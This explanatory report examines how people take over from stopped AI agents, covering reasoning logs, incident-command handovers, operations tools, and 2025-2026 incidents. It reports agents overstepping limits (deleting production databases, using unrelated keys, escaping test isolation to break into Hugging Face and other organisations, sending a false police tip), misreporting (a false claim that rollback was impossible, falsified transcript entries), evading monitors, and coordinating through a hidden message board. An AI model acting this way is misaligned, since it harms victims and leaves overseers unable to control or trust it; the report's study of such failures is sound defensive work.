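Under Hochberg's model, rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible could discourage concealed cheating. In the example above, concealed cheating earned 0.5, so an honest report on a task the agent knows to be impossible would need to earn more than that. If the reward is too high and few reports are checked, the agent will also give up on tasks it could have solved. According to Hochberg, OpenAI now rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI also leaves rewards unchanged on training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, to avoid teaching models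 concealment.

### What a responder can take from the reasoning

Recorded reasoning is safest when used as a list of things to look up. If the refund agent wrote that it should also switch off the reminder emails, the responder should search the log for that change, even though the handoff note omits it. If the emails don't appear in the reasoning, the responder still doesn't know whether the agent changed them. Google's run shows how often a model can act without mentioning the action in its reasoning, and many sessions contain no reasoning at all.

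A responder can use a stated reason to decide whom to ask, but shouldn't rely on it alone to decide whether to restart a job or release a payment.

Anthropic's tests of its monitoring systems provide another reason to read the log before the agent's explanations. One system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%, though people may react differently.

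When an explanation is written also matters. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to inserted questions. By the time it published the software, that share had fallen to nearly zero. This pattern comes from a single run, but for the invoice job, the text just before the pause is probably a better guide than an explanation written 130 refunds later.

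### Intention statements

A harness can also ask for something narrower than free reasoning: a short statement, before each action that changes something, of what the agent is about to do. This adds the agent's own words to the intention that the harness already logs. For the invoice job, it might contain four fields:

| Field | Agent's statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pause the nightly invoice job | Compare it with the next tool call |
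| Expected change | "Enabled" goes from true to false; nothing else changes | Compare the settings before and after |
| Reason | The job still contains the billing error | Read the cited report and ask the billing team |
| Reverse when | The billing manager confirms a fix | Ask the billing manager |

Software can check the first two fields within seconds. If the agent states that it will refund customer 137 but its next call pays customer 173, the harness can block the payment. Free-form reasoning is harder to check this way, because an agent may consider several actions, reject some and never state which one it chose. It is still worth keeping where possible, since it can include doubts or side effects that the fields don't cover.

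An experiment with a small model shows why the next action has to be part of the test. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents playing games wrote a short line stating their beliefs before each action. Adding a reward for that line left accuracy about the same on one set of games and lowered it on two others, in one case from 55.5% to 45.8%. Rewarding the line alone did not teach the agents when to continue and when to answer. With a different training method that also rewarded the outcome, scoring the beliefs improved accuracy in eight of nine settings. These results measure success at games, so they don't show whether the lines would help a person take over.

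A match between statement and action also does not show that the action was right. Mythos 5 could have stated that it would upload a package to the public registry, and its next call would have matched that statement. To stop the upload, the harness would have needed a list of permitted systems that came from the task and that the agent could not change.

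## How incident response teams hand over

Even with a good log and handoff note, the refund responder will soon be working with other people. Finance has to decide on the twelve large refunds, the billing team has to look at the invoice job, and the payment service's support staff may have to trace refund 137. Any of them could change something while the others are still reading about it. Whoever takes the morning shift will then have to work out what they all did, as well as what the agent did. Teams that run large online services had this problem long before they had agents, and they have published detailed accounts of how they handle it.

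### One commander and one team making changes

According to Google's *Incident Response*, firefighters set up the Incident Command System in 1968 to manage wildfires, and companies later adapted it to computer failures. In Google's version, an incident commander tracks the overall situation and assigns work. An operations lead repairs the system, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. The commander holds every role they haven't delegated, so one person can run a small incident.

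Google's earlier chapter on managing incidents adds that only the operations team should modify the system. In its invented example, an engineer is investigating failed datacenters when a colleague deploys a change without telling her. The remaining servers restart and then fail.

An agent that keeps working after a responder arrives can do the same damage as Malcolm, so the commander should either stop it or put it under the operations lead. Stopping it may take a while. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* cites several security chiefs who tested a kill switch and found that some AI services stopped only after a series of isolation steps.

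Google also has a planning role, whose duties include listing how the system differs from its normal state so that someone can restore it afterwards. In the refund run, the first change listed would be the paused invoice job.

### Live documents, timelines and runbooks

Google considers keeping a live incident document the incident commander's most important responsibility. Several people should be able to edit it at once, and it can be messy as long as the most important information is at the top. Google also advises against storing it in the software that the team is trying to fix.

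O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* reproduces Google's sample, about a Shakespeare search service that a newly discovered sonnet has overloaded. It starts with a summary, the incident's status, the chat channel where people can find the commander, and the name of the person in each role. It lists the next commander as "to be determined". The detailed status shows who last updated it and when, with a reminder to update it at least every four hours.

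The sample also lists exit criteria, the conditions for closing the incident. The team would close the refund incident once all 400 customers have received their money exactly once, someone has fixed the billing error, and the invoice job is running again. Without the last condition, the team could close the incident with billing still switched off.

Teams often keep a separate timeline. At PagerDuty, a company that sells incident response software, a scribe notes actions, owners and times in a chat channel. PagerDuty also records its conference calls in case the scribe misses something. Google uses bots to post alerts to a chat channel. When three or more people are involved, Google recommends a shared document for working theories, eliminated causes and useful evidence, which otherwise get lost in the conversation.

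For familiar problems, teams write runbooks, step-by-step procedures that an engineer can follow without being an expert on the system. In October 2017, the clocks on PagerDuty's internal time servers began to drift. The on-call engineer confirmed that the automatic repairs had run, completed the steps in the runbooks, and documented this in the team's channel, so people who joined later could see which standard remedies had failed. They spent the next eight hours working methodically through new ones, changing commanders every four hours. An agent that follows a runbook should also record the result of each step, so that its successor doesn't repeat them all.

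When an incident commander at Google hands over, they brief their replacement, ask "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stay on the call until the replacement firmly accepts. The other responders are then told who is in charge. For ordinary shift changes, *Async on-call handoff template (copy-paste for Slack, Notion, or Google Docs)* (2026), from the software company incident.io, recommends a written note and an overlap of 20 to 30 minutes, plus a live call if a serious incident is open. The incoming engineer still has to accept the pager explicitly.

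A stopped agent can't brief anyone, but its harness can keep paging people until one accepts, then log who accepted and when. Otherwise finance and the billing team may each assume the other is handling the refunds.

### A handover during a Google outage

Google's account of an outage in Kubernetes Engine includes a mid-incident handover. The service runs customers' software on groups of machines called clusters. At 6:41 a.m. Pacific time one Thursday, Zara, the on-call engineer in London, got an alert that attempts to create new clusters were failing. She declared an incident at 7:06, became its commander by default and opened a chat channel. At 8:22 she posted a summary of the investigation so far.

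Il-Seong, a senior engineer in Seattle, arrived at 8:45. He compared the time of that day's software release with the times of the alerts, ruled the release out, and started a working document. By 9:10 the channel had a dozen participants and nobody knew the cause. London normally handed over to Seattle at 10:00, but Zara gave Il-Seong command early because he had more experience of running incidents. The responders knew four things by this stage:

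- New clusters failed when their machines tried to register with the cluster's controller.
- The error message pointed to the component that signs security certificates.
- All cluster creation in Europe was failing, while other continents were fine.
- No other Google cloud service in Europe was having network or quota problems.

This is a good model for a short handoff note. Il-Seong learned from the last two facts where he didn't need to look, which he wouldn't have learned from a list of error messages.

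He also had two advantages that the refund responder lacks. He had worked on the incident for at least 25 minutes before taking command, and he made Zara his operations lead, so the person who had been there longest could still answer questions. An agent's successor may have only the written record. In this incident, the chat alone eventually reached 26,000 words, which would take more than an hour and a half to read.

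The team had a plausible cause by 9:56, but that doesn't prove the handover sped things up. Il-Seong introduced a formal structure, and his communications lead emailed a wide group of experts. A security engineer who responded then noticed that the certificate component wasn't starting. In its review, Google criticises the lack of coordination before Il-Seong took over, but we can't know how the outage would have gone with Zara still in command.

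### What software can fill in and what needs judgement

The certificate component depended on a file from Docker Hub, an outside library of software. A test download had failed in Europe and worked in the United States, so the team wrongly concluded that Docker Hub's copy was corrupt. They started two repairs, one of which involved about an hour of rebuilding software. At 11:29, an engineer called Tugay reported that the machines were getting the file from Google's own mirror of the library. Google deleted its corrupt copy at 11:59, and the errors had stopped by 12:11.

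People misinterpreted the test results, and a log of every command would have preserved those results without revealing the mistake. A state document therefore needs to label the current hypothesis as a hypothesis and include what would disprove it.

Accepting a hypothesis too early can also lead a team to lift a hold on a release. In May 2017, a Google engineer stopped a software release for the Google Home speaker after noticing strange traffic. A colleague linked the traffic to a known bug, and the team resumed the release, but the bug explained only some of the traffic. When the release reached every device on a Saturday in June, many users' speakers stopped responding properly.

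Here is how the work of filling in a state document might divide for the refunds, with invented details for the evening:

| Field | Who fills it in | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Harness | 20:47, request for refund 137 sent; no reply |
| Commands and changes | Harness | Invoice job changed from enabled to paused |
| Links to evidence | Harness | Log entries 2, 3, 276 and 277 |
| Current hypothesis | Agent can draft; operations lead decides | The service paid customer 137, but its reply got lost |
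| Rejected hypotheses | Agent can draft; operations lead decides | The whole payment service is down. Rejected because a lookup worked at 21:05 |
| Next decision | Commander | Whether to start the other 251 refunds before refund 137 is settled |
| Risks | Commander, with the teams affected | The lookup may not show recent payments yet |

The harness can fill in the first three rows even if the agent has crashed. The other rows require someone to decide what the facts mean and what matters most to the business. An agent may draft these rows well, but a person should be able to see that they are drafts.

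The quality of those drafts is changing quickly. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but still prone to mistaking correlation for causation. In October, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that an agent from the company Cognition had scored 100% on SREGym, a benchmark based on real incidents. Agents taking the benchmark have to find the root cause and fix the problem in the same run.

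### What current AI operations tools record

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for investigating and repairing problems in its cloud services. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event that the agent logs automatically: chat responses, model queries, tool calls, session starts and ends, decisions about which agent handles a request, handoffs between agents, cloud commands, snapshots of an incident's status, and people's approvals or rejections.

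Each tool call produces a start event with the request and an end event with the result, joined by a shared ID. This is close to the pair of entries that the refund log needs. A start without an end would reveal an unresolved call, provided the software saves the start before the call runs. The responder's other questions are harder to answer from the fields that Microsoft documents:

| Responder's question | What the documented events offer |
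|---|---|
| What was the goal? | The incident's title and the ID of the response plan |
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call, with its input and output |
| What else changed? | Only what the responder can infer from the calls; no field for earlier values |
| What is still running? | Sessions and calls that started but have no end event |
| What is uncertain? | No field for doubts, hypotheses or rejected causes |
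| What must nobody do yet? | Past approvals and rejections; no field for an approval that is still missing |

The agent's chat responses may fill some of these gaps, but the responder is then relying on the agent's own report. Two yes-or-no fields record whether the agent resolved the incident and whether it helped investigate. Neither field would distinguish an agent that investigated and changed nothing from one that tried a repair and made things worse.

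The responder also has to know how to find the events, because the log page opens with a query of a different table and must be changed to show what the agent did. Someone should save the right query in a runbook before an incident.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude acts as first responder when the systems that test and release the company's code fail. Claude sends subagents to examine different sources, combines their findings into a situation report, and checks that a fix has worked. It also writes daily and weekly summaries so that one engineer can pick up where another left off. The team had to revise the report format several times before people found it readable.

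After each incident, Claude adds the cause, the fix and any lesson to a running file, which it reads at the start of every new investigation. This should save time when a problem recurs. But if Claude records a wrong cause, later investigations will begin with that mistake, and the experiments on handoffs between agents suggest that earlier errors can be hard for a model to ignore. Recording how someone confirmed each cause would make a wrong entry easier to challenge.

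### Whether agents should respond first

Tane (2026), a software engineer, wants to go much further. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* argues that companies designed alerts, dashboards and on-call rotas to ration human attention, because only a person could investigate. Agents can now examine thousands of weak signals that would never justify waking an engineer. Tane would have them close false alarms, fix what they can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Each proposed code change would come with its full chain of evidence, so the engineer would only have to judge the change.

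Tane is building a company, Polylane, around this idea, but others have already put parts of it into practice. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that go from an alert to a proposed code change without routine human help.

Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully. But Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising when a problem is beyond it, and Hochstein worries about complex incidents in which the agent doesn't, tries to fix the problem and makes it worse. The people who arrive must then understand the original fault, the agent's failed repairs and how the two interact, possibly while the agent is still making changes.

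Kalache (2026), who works for the incident-management company Rootly, makes a different objection in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*. The article draws on "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away operators' routine practice but leaves them responsible for abnormal situations, so they need more skill and training than before. Kalache applies this to engineers, who learn how their systems behave by handling ordinary failures. If agents handle those, people will meet only the hardest incidents, with less experience to draw on.

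The two objections apply to different amounts of autonomy. DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) includes a ladder of five levels from its host, Darin Pope, which helps to separate them:

| What the agent or other software does | Can a failed repair make things worse before a person looks? | Do people lose practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a person | No | No |
| Restarts or rolls back after a known pattern | Yes | Some |
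| Investigates and suggests a cause | No | Yes, in diagnosis |
| Proposes a code fix for approval | No | Yes, in diagnosis and repair |
| Fixes and releases without a person | Yes | Yes |

Requiring approval therefore answers much of Hochstein's objection but very little of Kalache's. It may also do little good if the reviewer doesn't know the system. Pope's guest, Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, would now let an agent investigate at night, write a fix and page an engineer to approve it. His 22 engineers release half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, so the person approving a fix at 3 a.m. may be seeing that code for the first time. Pope said he didn't think he could hand over the pager.

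Tane responds to distrust of agents by saying that letting them submit code felt just as reckless a year earlier. He suggests a trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates a team's noisiest alert for two weeks, while engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent didn't. This is a safe way to start and takes little effort, but an alert that everyone already ignores is an easy test. The trial can't show what happens when an agent with permission to make changes meets an unfamiliar problem.

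Tane doesn't address lost practice directly, but in his example of a typical page, an engineer leaves dinner, opens four dashboards, decides that nothing is seriously wrong and goes back to the meal. Losing that kind of practice may do little harm. Kalache rejects the idea that engineers could learn by asking the agent to explain its work, because watching someone play tennis doesn't teach you to play. He recommends regular simulations, like those airline pilots use for engine failures, and Rootly has a partnership to provide them.

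If Hochstein is right, the agent's failed repairs need to be at the top of the handoff note, with the state of the system before each one. If Kalache is right, the note also has to explain what a well-practised engineer would have known, such as what the invoice job does and who depends on it.

### What companies have measured

Practitioners can show that a routine is workable and describe problems that a laboratory study might never include, such as a corrupt file in an unexpected place. They rarely measure a routine's effects. Google credits its incident management with reducing its average recovery time, but gives no figures for the reduction or comparison group.

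Anthropic reports that half of Claude's first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and that the quickest have identified the root cause in four minutes or less. This account comes from the engineer who built the system, who works at the company that sells it. Anthropic doesn't report how long its engineers used to take, how often the first analysis is wrong, or how people fare when they take over from Claude.

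Rachleff and colleagues report that Cognition's agent handled half of the incidents at one customer, AngelList, from start to finish. This is good evidence that agents can now do much of the work Tane describes. The takeovers were among the other half, and the percentage doesn't measure how well they went. A perfect benchmark score has the same limitation, because the agent never failed and left a person to continue.

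Average recovery times could improve while takeovers get worse, as Kalache predicts. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents that take an hour each and five hard ones that take five hours each, for an average of 72 minutes. An agent cuts the routine ones to ten minutes, but the hard ones now take ten hours because the engineers are out of practice. The average falls to 39.5 minutes. The company would have to report recovery times separately for incidents where a person took over from an agent to notice the problem.

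### Surveys of recovery practice

Few companies appear to have rehearsed such a takeover. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by ISACA, a professional association for information security and auditing, which found that 71% of organisations had run no exercises for AI incidents and 3% had mature runbooks for them. These incidents include data leaks, AI-assisted phishing and misuse by employees, so the figures apply only indirectly to stopped agents. Mascellino gives no sample size. In the article, ISACA's strategy chief recommends an AI maturity model from an institute that ISACA owns.

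Interest in recovery seems high. The Cloud Security Alliance cites research by Rubrik, a company that sells data recovery, in which 88% of security leaders wanted an undo button for agents' actions.

SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026) reports the most relevant survey, a set of in-depth interviews with 25 security and recovery practitioners. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm in SiliconANGLE's media network, conducted the interviews with its partner Qualitate for its own industry summit. The interviewers asked what would happen if an agent took a wrong action using legitimate permissions. Only four of the 25 organisations had rehearsed any AI or agent incident, even partially. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

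Faye (2026) adds in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* that 11 of the 25 admitted to gaps in their ability to reconstruct an agent's actions across systems. At least ten of the remaining 14 had never rehearsed an agent incident, so they may have gaps they don't know about.

Nineteen of the organisations had agents in production, and none of them let agents take high-risk actions without a person involved. That should make Hochstein's scenario less likely for now, although it depends on what each company counts as high-risk. A company might require approval for large refunds, as in the refund run, but still let the agent pause the invoice job by itself.

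## Case reports from incidents in 2025 and 2026

Few companies have rehearsed taking over from an agent, so much of what they know comes from incidents they were not prepared for. The best-documented cases range from the deletion of a single database to a break-in by about 700 agents.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

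Lemkin had two records to work from, his chat with the agent and the earlier database states that Replit's platform had saved automatically. The agent may have lacked information about what the platform saved, but it stated as fact that the data could not be restored. If Lemkin had believed this, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could restore with a built-in feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

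PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its data in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working on a test version of the system when it hit a problem with its credentials. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at the hosting company, Railway. Railway kept the backups with the volume, so the same request deleted them too, and the newest separate copy was about three months old.

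When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and hadn't checked. This account was more accurate than what Lemkin's agent had told him, but it didn't help anyone recover the data. PocketOS began piecing together its customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Only Railway could check whether the deleted data still existed, and the company later restored it.

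In both cases, it was easy to work out what the agent had done, but the owners didn't know what they could still recover. A log of the agent's actions would not have shown this. A handoff note for an agent with access to production data should therefore also record where the backups are, who can restore them, and whether the agent's credentials can delete them.

### Logs from the intruders' own machine

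In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed three days later. The company could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model they ran on.

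Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it.

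A much fuller timeline appeared in late July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. The company had recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action took place at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13.

Most of this came from logs that the agents left in a sandbox they had taken over and used to run their campaign. A customer of another cloud company had left the sandbox open. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs while it was stopping the intrusion. Its analysts matched the logged actions to commands, compared them with Hugging Face's own platform logs, and used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the parts that the agents had encrypted.

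Hugging Face's own logs could have covered only part of the campaign. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents did not enter the company's production systems until July 11, so the first two days happened elsewhere. Hugging Face later had to correct its wording on this point, because the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days but the activity inside its own systems was much shorter. The 17,600 figure counts only the actions the company recovered, so the agents may have taken more.

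### How OpenAI learned of its own role

OpenAI had more records of these agents than anyone else, and it had several warnings. OpenAI's technical report describes what its staff saw and when. The agents got software packages through a program called Artifactory, and had discovered that they could also use it to leave each other messages.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
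| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked some routes |
| July 7 | | Resumed the tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
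| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity linked to Artifactory | Began investigating and stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials were among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

OpenAI learned from the reply about those two credentials that both companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the account where the agents had stored files. This was nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* uses an earlier OpenAI talk that dates OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face to July 16, a day earlier than the technical report does. On either date, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were the intruders.

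The stolen credentials linked the two companies' records because the same unique string appeared in both, much as an idempotency key would link the records of refund 137. Neither company had planned this, and a break-in without stolen credentials might have taken longer to trace.

In an earlier failure at OpenAI, responders found the message board on June 27, but when their colleagues were repairing Artifactory on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand how important it was. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, though odd network activity is less surprising in a test that asks agents to attack software. The leaders might have known about the board in July if the June incident record had included an entry such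 as "agents are sending each other messages; do not restart until someone has blocked this."

Finding everything that was still running also took time. On July 20, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down. On July 29, they shut down one more version that the earlier sweep had missed.

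On July 19, agents running on a different model in a separate test found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. If a responder stops an agent without listing and removing what it created, other agents may be able to use what remains in the same way.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16, and METR reported on their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

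They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The board had 1.2 million relevant entries because agents had broken each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline, written from the target's perspective, describes the work of "the agent", in the singular.

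For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI about the gaps this left, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit.

To estimate how much was still missing, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, often because the agent's environment had been reset. A company could check its own logs the same way, for example by picking 20 payments from the payment service's records and looking for each one in the refund agent's log.

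Other gaps were harder to measure:

- **Times:** The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. The researchers had to estimate when individual actions happened, and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Other channels:** Agents also exchanged some messages and files in places that the copy of the board didn't cover.
- **Integrity of the board:** OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed it much, but could not rule this out.
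- **Integrity of the transcripts:** About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries.

### AI readers and their mistakes

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the three researchers could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers call them "often-unreliable" and say that reasonable human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of their errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

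The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent-looking description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change.

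GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. METR saw no specific sign that its AI readers had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

Hugging Face was much happier with its AI analysis than METR was, perhaps because it asked easier questions. Analysts can check a list of stolen credentials or the order of commands against a second log. METR mostly wanted to know how agents reasoned and worked together, and few other records could confirm the answers. Likewise, a responder who uses an AI model to read the refund log should trust it more to find the payment that got no reply than to explain why the agent paused the invoice job.

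Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which had not seen OpenAI's transcripts, inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning, but its report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. With 700 agents involved, both motives could have been present. If the agents wanted to steal solutions, responders need to know which files they took, but if they wanted to understand the scorer, responders also need to check whether any test results are still valid.

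### Handoff notes between the agents

The agents wrote handoff notes of their own. The agent that had started the main message board was running low on budget when it encountered a newer agent with the same task and much more budget left. It decided the newer agent could take over its research and sent it a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The newer agent decided it didn't need to repeat one inspection because its predecessor had already done it, and went on to assign work to hundreds of other agents.

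The investigators relied heavily on tracing each of these messages to the agents that wrote and read it, but the messages were hard for people to follow. The first one on the board was a few abbreviated words about a task with "no consumer". METR found that agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, and suggests that they shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. A company that lets its agents write notes for one another can't assume that people will be able to use those notes, even if the agents have no trouble with them.

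### The transcripts Anthropic's first search missed

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own records. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found the three break-ins at real organisations that it later studied with resampling.

Nobody had noticed the three incidents earlier, though the first dated from April. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and reached two of them, neither of which had detected the activity. The transcripts contained everything needed to find the incidents, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the models could reach the internet, so they had no particular reason to look.

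The review was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the many runs quickly for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set in which Claude did. Staff found the missed set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagents' logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

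That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and more often if the known incidents had influenced what the search looked for. Planting realistic examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds would give a better estimate of what it misses.

Speed affected the interpretation as well as the search. In September, Anthropic withdrew claims about its models' beliefs and partly blamed them on its wish to disclose quickly. Victims need early disclosure to secure their systems, but an organisation could separate the first list of affected systems from any explanation of the agent's behaviour.

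### A false tip to the police

Another incident went unnoticed for more than two months. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

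Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. That was 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic reported it to the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

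The police had the text of the tip, in which a supposed witness recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Nothing in it identified the writer as a model, although a careful reader might have wondered which description it meant, since the website did not give one. Anthropic had a log of which model wrote the tip and why, but nobody there had looked at it. The tip did little damage because it went to a spam folder and the police did not pass it on to investigators.

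The September search had not led Anthropic to report this case. That is consistent with its claim to have found nothing of similar severity, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the tip and the other cases disclosed with it as much less severe than the break-ins. But a search for unexpected internet access is a poor way to find this kind of mistake, because the model was supposed to be visiting live web pages and the access that exposed the break-ins would have looked normal here.

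Anthropic groups the cases in its October post into four categories, including bypassing a restriction to reach paywalled data. It has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Why reconstruction was difficult

The table compares what people had to work with in each case.

| Case | Most useful record | Who or what produced it | What people could not tell at first | Delay |
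|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Saved states of the database | Replit's platform | Whether a rollback would work | Until Lemkin tried it |
| PocketOS | Payments, calendars and emails | Outside services | Whether the deleted data still existed | Days |
| Hugging Face | Logs on an outside sandbox | The intruding agents | Whose agents they were | Three days to a first account, about two weeks to a full timeline |
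| OpenAI | Stolen credentials in stored files | The intruding agents | That its own agents were responsible | Nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Test transcripts | The test harness | Which tests had internet access | Up to about seven months |
| Police tip | Test logs | The test harness | That a model had sent a false tip | 72 days |

Several of these delays came from the lack of an up-to-date list. PocketOS needed a list of its backups and of what each access key could do. Anthropic needed to know which tests could reach the internet, and OpenAI needed to know which copies of its model were running. An agent's log can't fully replace such lists, because it may not show backups or open connections that the agent never used. Someone can write these lists in an afternoon before an incident, but assembling them during one may take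 days.

When the records were spread across several organisations, the investigation advanced when somebody found a detail that appeared in two organisations' records. Companies could make such matches easier by having their agents identify their operator in every request to an outside service. If the tip form had included Anthropic's name and a contact address, the police could have raised the alarm on July 18. An agent that is deliberately breaking in might omit this information, so the harness or network would have to add it.

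There were so many records that incidents captured in the logs were hard to find. METR's investigation cost roughly $300 in AI credits per transcript, including the analysis of the message board. At that rate, reading all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would cost over $40 million. Most runs are probably much shorter than the ones METR read, so the real cost would be lower, but nobody could afford to study 481 million transcripts this closely. Companies therefore have to search for particular signs, and may miss an incident that lacks them. If the harness marked actions that changed something outside the test, such as submitting a form or publishing a package, reviewers could read those first.

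False accounts caused less delay than any of these problems, at least in the published cases. Lemkin disproved his agent's claim about rollback by trying a rollback, which worked as a check because the claim was specific and could be tested on the platform. The falsified transcript entries are more worrying because investigators use transcripts to check everything else, and METR could say only that it had found no large or subtle falsification.

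### How these cases became public

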